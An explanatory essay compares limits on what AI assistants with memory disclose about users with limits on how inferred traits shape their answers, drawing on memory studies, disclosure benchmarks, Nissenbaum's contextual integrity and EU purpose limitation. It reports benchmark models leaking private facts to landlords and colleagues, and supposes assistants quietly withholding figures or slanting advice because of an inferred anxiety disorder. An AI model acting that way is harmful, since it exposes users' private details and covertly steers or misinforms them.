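# Should AI assistants limit how they use what they infer about users, or only what they reveal?

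## What assistants infer about users, and two ways to limit it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, draft text and carry out tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in April 2024, and Anthropic and Google have since done the same for Claude and Gemini. Memory is information about a user that an assistant keeps from earlier conversations or connected accounts and can use in later answers. It allows personalization, which means changing an answer because of who the user is, or who the system takes the user to be. For example, a user who has already mentioned being vegetarian can ask for recipes and get vegetarian ones without explaining again.

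An inferred trait is something an assistant concludes about a user from evidence without being told, such as a health condition, a political leaning or a level of expertise. Such a trait can affect an answer that never mentions it, and people disagree about whether rules should cover that effect. A disclosure limit restricts what an assistant may reveal about a user, and to whom. A use limit restricts which features of an answer a given trait may affect, whether or not the answer mentions the trait. Defenders of disclosure limits can appeal to contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is intact when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. Defenders of use limits can appeal to purpose limitation, the legal principle that personal data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. A more drastic option, the inference limit,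 forbids the assistant to draw or store the conclusion at all.

### How memory reaches an answer

Talking to an assistant does not change its language model's parameters, the billions of numbers fixed by training. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) describes memory as the model rereading selected notes. The application around the model places notes about the user beside each new message, and the model processes all of this as one text, called its context. A stored note left out of the context cannot affect what the model writes.

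In ChatGPT's original memory system, the model could call a tool named "bio" during a conversation to save a sentence or two about the user. Claude now works similarly. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, it saves individual topics during a chat, unprompted or on request, and keeps a separate memory for each project.

A second method summarizes whole conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a background process that goes through a user's past chats and keeps an updated summary of the person. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes this process and the more capable version that replaced it. The programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print its summary of him, which the application inserted into every new chat. According to his *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025), the summary covered his preferred style of answer,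 his interests, his home in Half Moon Bay, California, and his fondness for pelicans. He had noticed the effect earlier, when he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and got one with a large "Half Moon Bay" sign he hadn't asked for in the background.

Connected accounts give an assistant much more material from which to infer things about a user. With the user's permission, Gemini can draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and search history. This is far more than a model can take in at once, so Google's system selects and condenses what seems relevant. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, calls this step "context packing". The model can still draw wrong conclusions from this material. In Venkatachary's example, it may conclude from a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user likes heavy metal, when the tickets were a present for a brother. Woodward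 (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, gives the example of a parent who dislikes golf but appears in hundreds of photographs at a golf course because their son plays.

Retrieval is the step between storage and answer. A common technique is to turn each stored passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for the passages closest in meaning to the new question. In Loomba and Leong's example, when a user asks for dinner suggestions, the system may fetch an old note about a gluten allergy. ChatGPT searches a user's history when context is likely to improve the answer, not for every response, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*. Admission is the decision whether to include a stored memory in the text given to the model. Users normally see none of this. ChatGPT may list sources under an answer, but OpenAI warns that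 the list may leave out factors that shaped the response.

Not all notes are readable, either. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It's (Getting) Personal*, describe user modeling, in which a second AI system compresses a person's behavior into a string of numbers. It can be hard even to tell which characteristics such a profile captures.

### Stated, stored and freshly inferred

An assistant can have three kinds of knowledge about its user: what the user said, what the system inferred and stored, and what the model infers while answering.

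Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, distinguish what a user states from what a model infers with the example of Alice, who wants help with a short email asking her manager for sick leave. Alice has said that she wants the leave, but not what her position is, how she gets on with her manager or what is wrong with her. A model with general knowledge of workplaces can still plausibly guess all three. If the system writes those guesses into memory, they become stored inferences, and next month they may appear in the context alongside facts she supplied herself, perhaps with nothing to tell the two apart.

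An assistant can make fresh inferences about a user from the current conversation alone, so deleting every stored entry wouldn't prevent them. This is usually called *implicit personalization*. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the examples of a user who mentions a Kwanzaa celebration, writes "no cap" or asks about playground games. The model may then tailor its recommendations to the ethnicity or age it associates with the cue.

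Whether a model forms anything like an internal picture of its user is less certain than some published results suggest. In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recover a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model. The probes were right more than 90% of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier that saw only the wording of the conversations, and used no language model, scored 0.92 to 0.98 on the same attributes. Because the text itself contained the cues, the probes' accuracy cannot establish that the model had formed a picture of its user, though it may have. Stored conclusions about users are therefore easier to regulate than fresh inferences. An auditor can list, delete or withhold a stored conclusion, but can detect a fresh inference mainly through its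 effect on answers.

### What 2,050 memory entries contained

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how much of an assistant's memory consists of inferred traits. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, nearly all from Europe and the United States, requested copies of their data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and donated them to the researchers. The files of 65 of these users contained 2,050 memory entries written with the bio tool, and the researchers traced each entry to the user message that triggered it.

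ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked. This figure comes from searching the triggering messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "save", which found only 84 requests. The search would miss unusually phrased requests, but it is unlikely to miss enough to change the result much. In a larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) ran a similar search on 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and classed 95% as unasked.

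Dash and colleagues estimated that 28% of the entries held personal data as the GDPR defines it. About 7% held data in the special categories that the regulation protects more strictly, which include health, religion and political opinion, and 54% of participants had at least one such entry. OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unprompted. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the entries, and it agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time on a test sample.

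Psychological insights, which include any reference to a mental state, appeared in 52% of the entries. Almost three quarters of these entries recorded a desire, such as a goal or a simple preference, and 14% recorded an emotion. One entry recorded a user's fear of failure over career decisions, which is much closer to the traits at issue here than a wish to get fitter.

Most of what ChatGPT stored in the study was what people had told it. GPT-4o was used to classify each memory by whether it followed from what the user had written. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, though some of that last group probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to. The study also found that 84% of the memories were grounded in the user's context, but this is a less useful guide because it measures the words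 that entries share with the user's whole history, including earlier memories. The overlap with the triggering message alone is 47%. An entry can also repeat the user's words and still go beyond them. For example, when one participant asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana.

Zaman and Hoque found temporary complaints, such as a cough with a slight fever, stored as ongoing conditions, which suggests how a passing remark can be recorded as a trait. Their headline figure, that 41% of entries contained health-related disclosures, needs more caution. Most of these disclosures were details like age, gender or occupation. The same classifier also gave 82% of all entries its lowest risk score, which was meant only for text without personal health data, so the two figures cannot both be right.

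Both studies also describe a system that ChatGPT no longer uses by default. In June 2026 OpenAI began moving users to memory that the background process writes and revises. Users now see a summary, which OpenAI says does not contain every detail the assistant can use. Zaman and Hoque report that, as far as they could tell, the data export no longer includes the entries. Nobody outside the company can currently repeat the count, and the share of inferred traits in today's memory may be higher or lower than one in seven.

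### Dana's four requests

An invented user, Dana, illustrates the difference between the rules. Over several months she has told her assistant that she sleeps badly before meetings, rehearsed phone calls with it and asked for breathing exercises. She has never mentioned a diagnosis, but the assistant has inferred that she has an anxiety disorder and stored that conclusion, which may be false. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which models made similar inferences from text, about depression, stress or suicidal thoughts.

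Dana now asks for an email to her employer about moving a presentation, advice on a job offer, the side-effect rate of a vaccine, and help in a crisis.

| Request | What a disclosure limit requires | What a use limit requires |
|---|---|---|
| Email to her employer | The email does not state the disorder or let the employer work it out | The reasons given and the tone are those that a user without the stored trait would get |
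| Advice on a job offer | The assistant does not pass the trait to the recruiter or anyone else | The trait does not change which option the assistant recommends |
| Side-effect rate of a vaccine | As above | The figure is the same for every user; the wording around it may differ |
| Help in a crisis | The assistant tells no third party, unless the rule has an exception for emergencies | The trait may shape tone and suggestions, but not whether the assistant urges emergency care |

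The email shows that a disclosure limit can require much more than leaving out a word. If the draft asks for "a calmer setting" and apologises three times, an attentive manager may guess what was left out. *InferPriv* (2026) is a benchmark for this problem. It gives an assistant a memory containing signs of one sensitive attribute, asks it to write a routine message, and tests whether the message can reveal the attribute.

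The two rules give different results for the job offer. The job pays better and involves public speaking. Only Dana reads the advice, so no information reaches an outsider, and a disclosure limit lets the assistant advise her to decline because of the stored trait while giving the commute as its reason. A use limit on the recommendation forbids that, but the assistant can still tell any user that the job involves a lot of public speaking and ask how they feel about it. If Dana replies that it frightens her and that she wants this weighed, the advice may take it into account because she supplied the information herself for this purpose.

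Suppose the best estimate for the risk of a serious reaction to the vaccine is one in 100,000. To spare an anxious reader, an assistant might write "very rare" and omit the number. That would reveal nothing it had inferred about Dana, but it would give her a poorer answer than her neighbour gets, and she couldn't tell. A use limit on factual content would prevent this and still allow a gentler explanation, because a use limit can apply to some features of an answer without covering all of it.

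In a crisis, a use limit on everything would do harm. If Dana writes that she cannot breathe and is terrified, her history may help the assistant find words and exercises that have worked before. OpenAI already treats this case separately. When the danger is unusually high, ChatGPT may draw on some context for safety reasons, even for users who have switched memory off. But the trait can also mislead the assistant, which might read chest pain as another panic attack and fail to send her to a hospital. For this reason, one feature, the advice to seek emergency care, stays under the limit in the table.

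Existing controls do not fit neatly into these categories. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" button reduces future references to a detail without deleting its source, and OpenAI does not specify whether the detail also stops influencing answers. Gemini aims to avoid making proactive assumptions about sensitive data such as health, according to Woodward. Whether silently steering Dana away from the job would break that rule depends on how the rule is read. Anthropic's approach is closer to an inference limit. By default, Claude does not store health, politics, religious beliefs and similar topics, according to the company's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (2026). FENCE, a research system described in *What should AI forget?* by Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), keeps whole conversations out of memory when they touch on categories the user has chosen, but the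 assistant can still use them in the current exchange. With either system, Dana's assistant might never have stored the trait, though the model could still infer her anxiety from the way she writes.

A system can combine the rules. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (2026) describes memory permissions with one setting for whether the assistant may state a fact when asked and another for which recommendations the fact may inform. Under these permissions, the assistant may never infer a personality trait from the fact.

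### A formal version

Let *q* be the user's question, *t* the trait, *m* everything else in memory and *M* the assistant, so that *M*(*q*, *m*, *t*) is the answer. Language models pick their words partly at random, and the same inputs can yield different answers, so *M*(*q*, *m*, *t*) has a probability distribution. Let *g* be a function that extracts one feature from an answer, such as the option it recommends, the side-effect rate it gives or whether it urges emergency care. A use limit on *g* holds when the distribution of *g*(*M*(*q*, *m*, *t*)) is the same for every value of *t*:

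Pr[*g*(*M*(*q*, *m*, *t*)) = *y*] = Pr[*g*(*M*(*q*, *m*, *t*′)) = *y*] for all *y*, *t* and *t*′.

One of the values of *t* is "no trait on record". The rule also has to specify which questions and memories it covers, so that different terms can apply to a crisis and a job offer.

In the job offer example, *g* is the assistant's recommendation. If the assistant recommends acceptance in 70% of runs when its memory doesn't mention her anxiety disorder and in 45% when it does, it violates the limit on *g*, even if every answer is polite and plausible and none mentions her health. A reader can't detect this violation from any single answer, but can often detect a breach of a disclosure limit that way, for example by finding the disorder mentioned in the email.

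The formula also explains why the two rules nearly coincide for the email. Let *g* be the complete text. If its distribution is the same for every value of *t*, an employer who reads it learns nothing about *t* beyond what *q* and *m* already reveal. But *m* may include a standing appointment with a therapist, and the assistant could mention it in every version of the email, satisfy the equation exactly and still expose Dana. Following the rule on disclosure also doesn't ensure following the rule on use, because an assistant can keep a trait entirely from third parties and still use it to decide what to tell Dana herself.

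Because the test holds *q* and *m* fixed, it doesn't detect the use of proxies, which are pieces of information that predict a protected trait closely enough to stand in for it. The appointment is a proxy, so an assistant that treats Dana as anxious because of it passes the test as long as the stored label makes no difference. When the model instead infers her anxiety from the phrasing of the question, there is no separate *t* to vary. Testing for that effect requires rewriting the question, which may change what she is asking. The definition therefore fits stored traits well, but to cover proxies and fresh inference, a use limit would also have to specify which proxies and which cues in the question count as the trait.

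## The case for limiting only what is revealed

The familiar privacy harm happens when the wrong person finds something out, as when an employer learns of an illness or a family learns of a pregnancy. Assistants that write messages for their users can cause this harm directly. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) had language models write messages from stored facts about invented people. One model, negotiating a lease, told the landlord that the state nursing board had suspended the user's licence. A landlord who reads that may turn the user down, and nobody can take the message back. A disclosure limit targets this harm and leaves the assistant free to use what it knows in every other way.

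Defenders of limiting only what is revealed can argue that an assistant should stay free to use what it infers, because an adviser who ignores what they know gives worse advice. A doctor who knows that a patient panics in enclosed spaces explains a brain scan differently and may book a wider scanner. A friend who knows about a divorce doesn't suggest the restaurant where the couple got engaged. Neither of them says why, and most people would call that tact. A use limit covering wording and suggestions would forbid an assistant from doing the same. People resent the retelling rather than the use. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, gives the example of the anger we feel when a good friend tells others about our troubled marriage.

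Medical confidentiality shows how keeping information from outsiders can help an adviser use it. Nissenbaum points out that patients who fear their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, move from one doctor to another or stay away. Doctors keep secrets partly so that patients will tell them things they can act on. By the same reasoning, Dana will tell the assistant about her sleepless nights only if she trusts it not to tell others, and telling it does her little good if it then ignores what she said.

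It is also easier to check what an assistant reveals than how its inferences influence its answers. Dana can read the draft before she sends it to her employer, and an auditor can check it against a list of facts it shouldn't contain. This advantage is smaller when an assistant hints at a fact, or when it exchanges messages with other software without showing them to the user.

### Nissenbaum's account of information flows

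Contextual integrity provides a theoretical basis for this position. Nissenbaum (2004) introduced it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where the older idea of privacy as secrecy is of little help. She proposed that gathering and sharing information should fit the setting and follow its norms of distribution. At first she treated norms about what information is appropriate separately from norms about its transmission. Nissenbaum (2007) explains in *Privacy in Context* that later attempts to formalize the theory showed that both could be parts of one kind of norm.

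In the 2019 version, such a norm has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, such as consent, confidentiality or a court order. Nissenbaum describes senders and recipients by their roles, so a recipient would be "doctor" rather than "Person A".

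Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, describes a mortgage applicant who signs a waiver that lets the bank see their credit report. The credit bureau Equifax is the sender, the bank is the recipient and the applicant is the subject. The type of information is the contents of the credit report, and the condition for sharing it, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle, is the subject's signed waiver. If Equifax sold the same report to a dating site, the recipient and the transmission principle would change, and the applicant could object even though the information was the same.

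Breaking an established norm counts against a practice, but the practice may still be justified, since new technology often improves on old habits. In a second stage, Nissenbaum therefore considers who gains and who loses, how the new flow of information affects wider values such as fairness and freedom, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. In health care, those purposes include curing disease and relieving pain.

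The theory readily supports a disclosure limit in the case of Dana's email. The assistant is the sender, her employer is the recipient, Dana is the subject, and the type of information is a health condition. By asking to move a presentation, Dana authorized the assistant to pass on a new date, but not to mention her disorder. The assistant's developer can't justify the disclosure by arguing that the system inferred the disorder from remarks Dana made freely. On Nissenbaum's account, the norms for sharing information about heart disease are just as strict when a company can infer the disease from someone's weight and habits, and the same would hold for an anxiety disorder inferred from requests for breathing exercises.

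Nissenbaum's theory also seems not to apply to silent use. She defines a flow as the passage of information from one party to another, and she rejects any presumption that flows should be stopped. If the assistant passes nothing to anyone, there appears to be no flow to judge.

### How CIMemories tests disclosure

Researchers who test language models have mostly applied contextual integrity to what a model reveals. *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (Schneier, 2026) quotes one project's abstract, which defines the theory as "what is the appropriate information to share while carrying out a certain task". *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) reviewed nine earlier studies and found only one that judged information flows by their appropriateness, as the theory requires. The other eight recast privacy as preventing leaks, minimizing data or obeying the law. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also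 objected that these studies treated the task as the "context", whereas Nissenbaum means a whole sphere of social life with its own roles and purposes.

CIMemories appeared later that year and is the best-known test of this kind for assistants with memory. Mireshghallah and colleagues built ten synthetic users. A program generated each user's name, age and address, and the researchers drew three life events per user, such as a promotion or an affair, from a prepared list. A language model then invented facts that fit those events, covering nine areas of the user's life, including health, money, housing and legal matters. The average profile held 147 facts. The researchers also wrote 49 tasks by hand, each pairing a purpose with a recipient, such as a loan application with a bank's loan officer.

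The benchmark labels each pair of fact and task *necessary* if the message should include the fact and *inappropriate* if it should not. A blood pressure reading, for example, is necessary in a message to a doctor but inappropriate in one to a financial adviser. GPT-5 assigned the labels while playing three characters taken from surveys of attitudes to privacy: one who guards it strictly, one who weighs costs and benefits, and one who is unconcerned. The researchers scored only pairs on which all three agreed every time. This restricts the test to fairly clear cases, but GPT-5 determined which cases were clear and was also one of the models tested.

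Each model then received a user's complete memory and a task, and wrote the message five times. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, listed the facts each message revealed. The violation score is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. The completeness score is the share of necessary facts it included. Both scores are needed because a model that revealed nothing would have a perfect violation score but leave out the facts the task required.

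Violation rates ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B, an open model. GPT-4o was also the least complete, including only 44% of the necessary facts, compared with 58% for Qwen. GPT-5 had a violation rate of 25.1% and included 57% of the necessary facts. Telling GPT-5 to put privacy first reduced both violations and completeness. Letting a Qwen model reason before writing worked better, reducing violations with little loss of completeness.

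The figure of 69% does not mean that 69% of messages leaked something, or that a typical message revealed 69% of what it should have withheld. It accumulates over many chances. From the benchmark's averages, each fact had to stay out of about 26 tasks, and with five drafts of each a model had about 130 chances to reveal it. If every chance were equal and independent, a leak rate of 0.9% per draft would be enough:

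1 − (1 − 0.009)^130 ≈ 0.69.

The average rate would be higher if leaks cluster in certain facts, as they probably do. Even a 0.9% rate means roughly three leaked facts for every four messages, because each message has about 84 facts to withhold. Accumulation also explains GPT-5's results. Its violation rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, and reached 25.1% only when the researchers counted all five drafts.

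The scores are too low in another respect. The judge counted a fact only if the message stated its entire value explicitly, and was instructed to ignore anything implied. A draft that only hinted at Dana's anxiety would pass. CIMemories therefore measures only the most obvious breaches of a disclosure limit, and the 2025 models committed many of them.

### Newer models in shared workplaces

Later tests show that disclosure is still a problem. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues) found violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9% for assistants that handle company information. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, in workplaces where several people share one system. Such a system can expose a fact in the finished work, in messages between its agents (copies of the model that act for different employees), or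 in a memory that the wrong colleague's agent can read.

Each fact in the 265 PiSAs scenarios has one label for whether it should be used for the task and another for which employees may have it. The researchers based the first label on written decision rules, so it depends less on a model's opinion than the labels in CIMemories do. In the hospital scenarios, for example, a patient who is not clinically stable stays in hospital, so a doctor's report of instability is the only fact the discharge coordinator needs. If the patient is stable, the decision also depends on how well they can walk and who can help them at home.

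When one agent had access to everything and was told to protect privacy, the models brought up between 19% (GPT-6 Astra) and 50% (Kimi-K2.5) of the inappropriate facts in at least one of three runs. Giving each employee a separate agent reduced the average from 37% to 19% in the better of two arrangements, but the agents also collected less of the information they needed. For Claude Fable 5.1, inappropriate facts fell from 40% to 11% and completeness fell from 99% to 68%. Across both arrangements, at least 80% of each model's runs contained an inappropriate disclosure, exposed something to the wrong employee or missed a necessary fact. The failure rate would be lower if it counted only privacy failures.

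Adding a mixture of private and shared memory led GPT-5.6 Sol agents to leak fewer inappropriate facts in their messages, partly because they sent fewer messages. But it also raised the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong employee from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions.

The kind of fact mattered a great deal. Working as a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol brought up only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task. It brought up 36% of private details attached to a fact it needed, such as the medical appointment that explains why a colleague is busy from ten to eleven, and 43% of facts that looked relevant but weren't supposed to affect the decision. Mireshghallah and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in GPT-5, which told a financial aid office most of the financial facts the office needed, along with others it didn't need. Dana's email is a hard case of this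 type because her anxiety may be the reason she wants to move the presentation.

A model that passes such a test may fail it after further training. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained six models on 3,000 examples of office assistance in which the assistant consulted whatever emails and files it judged relevant without asking. None of the examples contained a privacy violation, but accuracy fell by an average of 70% relative to the original models on PrivacyLens, which tests whether an agent shares information appropriately, and by 15% on CIMemories. Training on examples with the same requests, but in which the assistant asked permission first, changed the results by less than 1.5%. The models were older, the newest being GPT-4.1, but the result is a reason to repeat disclosure tests whenever a developer or customer retrains a model.

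These results support the disclosure-only view as a position on what to fix first, since assistants still fail at limiting disclosure, which is the less demanding task. They also weaken the claim that disclosure limits are the practical choice. Breaches are comparatively easy to find, but no tested system avoids them while still sharing everything a task requires.

### When the user is the only reader

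In most conversations with an assistant, no one but the user receives what the assistant says. Suppose Dana, who is anxious before meetings, asks whether to take a job. She already knows about her anxiety, so almost any answer would satisfy a limit on disclosure, including advice to decline the job.

CIMemories cannot detect this, because every task in it is a message to someone else. An assistant could withhold every inappropriate fact from landlords and employers, score zero violations, and still talk Dana out of every job that involves public speaking. BenchPreS comes a little closer by testing whether models wrongly apply a user's stored preferences, which can affect a message without appearing in it, but its messages also go to third parties. PiSAs comes closest of the three. Its labels concern what a decision should rest on, and when it tests a single agent, it counts a fact as a violation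 if the agent includes it in the notes it uses to decide, even if no colleague sees them. It does not test whether that fact changed the decision.

A disclosure limit offers the lone user some protection. Someone may be looking over Dana's shoulder, or she may forward the answer. She may also not know what the assistant has inferred, and being told by software that she has an anxiety disorder could distress her, whether or not it is true. Norms can also govern what people learn about themselves. Nissenbaum cites a US health privacy rule under which patients may see their psychotherapy notes only if their psychiatrist approves. These protections do not affect the advice Dana gets about the job.

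Defenders can answer that bad advice is not a privacy problem and that other rules already deal with it. If the assistant blames the commute when its recommendation really depends on her anxiety, it is being dishonest. If it gives her a vaguer figure for a vaccine's side effects than it gives her neighbour, it is being less informative than it should be. This answer works well when the assistant says something false, but less well when it chooses among true statements. Suppose it lists four real drawbacks of the job and one advantage, but would have listed more advantages than drawbacks for a user without the stored trait. Every statement is accurate, and the trait has not been revealed. A general duty to give good advice might cover the case, but enforcing it would require finding out what part the trait played, as enforcing a use limit would. Experiments described later in the report suggest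 that this is possible, since traits an assistant never mentions can sometimes be inferred from its answers.

Nissenbaum has acknowledged a related gap in her own theory. The computer scientist Anupam Datta, who helped to formalize it, urged her to add a sixth parameter for how information is used, because US privacy rules for health and finance often refer to use. In 2019 she wrote that she was "increasingly persuaded" that this might be necessary. Her reason was that a company can acquire data by buying the firm that holds it, even where the rules would have forbidden that firm to hand it over. Corporate takeovers differ considerably from an assistant advising its own user, but her concern about them shows that she did not regard control over flows as obviously sufficient.

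### Whether reuse inside one assistant is a flow

Contextual integrity may also cover silent use without a sixth parameter. Dana mentioned her sleepless nights while asking about her health, and the assistant used them in a conversation about her career. If that counts as a flow from one context to another, the theory already restricts it, and defenders of disclosure limits cannot cite the theory to argue that such use should be unrestricted.

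The argument for calling undisclosed use a flow of information rests on Nissenbaum's use of roles. A company doctor might also sit on the promotions committee. Suppose she treats an employee for panic attacks and later votes against promoting him because of them, without telling the other members. Although the information never leaves her, most people would say that something the employee told a doctor has reached a manager, and that it shouldn't have. An assistant that gives health advice in the morning and career advice in the afternoon also has two roles, and its memory carries information between them.

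One reply is that an assistant serving one person is a single context. On this view, the doctor is the wrong comparison because she has duties to both the company and her patient, while the assistant works for Dana in both conversations. The assistant is more like a close friend or a private secretary, who is useful because they hear about every part of someone's life. People don't expect a friend who heard about the panic attacks over dinner to forget them when the talk turns to work. Dana also chose an assistant with memory, and may have chosen it for that reason. Nissenbaum's theory allows for this reply. She accepts that technology can change the outlines of contexts, and in 2007 she treated web search as an apparently new context whose nature was still to be determined.

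Nissenbaum's 2015 article creates difficulties for this reply, however. In 2012 the Obama White House had proposed that companies should respect the context in which people provide their data, and businesses were offering their own interpretations of "context". Nissenbaum considered four: a technology platform, an industry, a business model and a social domain such as health care, education or work. She argued that only the last would improve on existing practice. If a company's business model defines the context, the company can approve almost any use of data by describing its business broadly enough. The same objection applies to "one assistant, one context" when two conversations share only a product, since using the telephone to call both a doctor and an employer does not make medicine and employment one context.

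The reply is stronger if it relies on the role of a confidant and not on the product, but it then depends on whether assistants really fill that role. Unlike a typical friend, Dana's assistant belongs to a company with an interest in the conversation, may not be able to report what influenced its answer, and inferred a disorder she never mentioned. Users may also differ in what they want. Someone who talks to an assistant every evening may want it to remember everything, while someone who uses it for work and occasionally asks about a rash may not. The reply seems sound for people who have knowingly asked for a confidant, but weak as a description of everyone who left memory switched on.

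Whether reuse counts as a flow between contexts doesn't settle how the assistant should behave. If it does, a norm may still permit it, for instance when Dana consents or is in danger. If everything happens in one context, the second stage of Nissenbaum's analysis still involves evaluating whether the practice serves that context's purposes. People who suspect that mentioning their health will affect the career advice they get may stop mentioning it, as patients do when they distrust a doctor's discretion.

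Even if the flow argument succeeded completely, it would support a different rule from the use limit defined earlier. The flow rule would determine whether a fact from the health conversation may enter the career conversation at all, but would provide little guidance on which features of an answer the fact may change once it is there. For example, Dana's anxiety is a health fact and her vaccine question is about health, so no information crosses from one context to another when the assistant leaves out the side-effect rate to spare her feelings.

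## The case for limiting use as well

The case for limiting use starts from the fact that users may not notice when an assistant uses what it has inferred about them. If Dana finds her anxiety disorder mentioned in a draft email, she can delete the sentence, correct the assistant or switch memory off. But if the assistant leaves the side-effect rate out of an answer about a vaccine because of her disorder, without mentioning it, she doesn't know there is anything to correct.

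The assistant's inference may also be false. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. A memory system that infers too much may record that the user is no longer allergic, and the saved mistake then "quietly shapes future recommendations". People usually correct a false statement about themselves as soon as they read it, but they can't correct a false inference that an assistant acts on without stating. A strict limit on disclosure may prolong the error by keeping the assistant from raising the subject.

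An obvious remedy is to have the assistant say what it took into account. That would help Dana with the job offer only if the assistant can accurately report what influenced its answer, and OpenAI warns that the sources ChatGPT lists may be incomplete. The remedy makes little sense for the vaccine question, since telling Dana that the assistant withheld a number because of her anxiety is a poor substitute for giving her the number.

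### Facts, unequal treatment and pressure

Facts do not depend on who asks about them, though some traits change which facts apply to a person. If a woman asks about a drug and the assistant knows she is pregnant, it should tell her the drug's risks in pregnancy. Dana's anxiety, however, doesn't change her chance of reacting to a vaccine, only what the assistant expects her to want to hear or be able to bear. If an assistant gave users different figures for such reasons, they also couldn't check their answers against each other's.

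Medical law has dealt with a similar problem. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a diabetic woman had faced a 9–10% risk of a dangerous complication if she gave birth vaginally. Her obstetrician didn't tell her, partly because she thought women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean. The complication occurred, and the baby suffered severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about any risk that would matter to a reasonable person in their position, or that the doctor should know would matter to this particular patient. Doctors may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health, but not to prevent her from making a choice they consider unwise. Under this rule, knowing a patient well is usually a reason to tell her more.

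A company can also treat people unequally without revealing anything about them. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, the group of regulators that then advised on EU data protection law, gave an example in its *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013). An online shop sells organic vegetable boxes. Without telling its customers, it installs software that detects whether they use an Apple or a Windows computer and gives the Windows users bigger discounts. No outsider learns anything about the customers, but the Apple users unknowingly pay more. The regulators considered this use of data obviously incompatible with the purpose of selling vegetables.

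All personalization treats people differently, and nobody minds that a vegetarian gets different recipes. Different treatment is a serious problem when a lot is at stake and the trait is one that shouldn't put people at a disadvantage. If an assistant steers a million anxious users away from better-paid jobs, they may earn less as a group even though no employer has discriminated against any of them. Limiting what the assistant reveals can't prevent this, because the employers never had the information.

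The last part of the argument concerns autonomy. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum describe manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weak points in how a person makes decisions. Nissenbaum, whose theory of information flows is the main support for limiting only disclosure, therefore also helped to describe a harm that needs no disclosure. Suppose the assistant describes Dana's new job as standing up in front of forty people every week. The description may be accurate and wouldn't bother most users, but it influences Dana because of a fear she doesn't know the system has taken into account. She may then mistake the pressure for her own judgement of the job.

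This argument has weaknesses. Dana loses the same control over her decision whether or not the assistant intends to influence her, and that matters more than whether the influence counts as manipulation. Many people think manipulation requires an intention, and an assistant may slant its advice only because its training rewarded answers that users liked. A more important weakness is that knowledge of a person's weak points can also help her decide well. An assistant that asks Dana whether she wants to count her dread of presentations against the job uses the same history, but it does so openly and lets her decide how much the dread matters. The argument therefore supports a limit on hidden influence over choices. It gives little reason to object to a gentler tone, which Dana can see for herself and which does her no harm.

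The EU's AI Act already addresses the worst cases. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they materially distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. An anxiety disorder might count as a disability, but one piece of slanted career advice would probably not be harmful enough for the ban to apply.

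### From data banks to the GDPR

The idea of restricting use separately from disclosure is about as old as data protection. In 1973 the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, adopted a resolution on private companies' electronic data banks. According to the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, the resolution held that companies should not use stored information for new purposes or pass it to third parties without authorization.

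Seven years later the OECD, whose members were mostly rich democracies, adopted privacy guidelines that influenced legislation well beyond Europe. According to the OECD's *The Evolving Privacy Landscape*, governments worried that more intensive use of personal data threatened privacy, and that restricting the flow of information would damage the world economy. Under the guidelines, organizations must specify their purposes by the time they collect personal data, and later uses must serve those purposes or others "not incompatible" with them. The "use limitation principle", which the OECD (2013) kept when it revised the guidelines, requires the person's consent or legal authority before data may be "disclosed, made available or otherwise used" for any other purpose. The word "otherwise" makes disclosure one kind of use among several.

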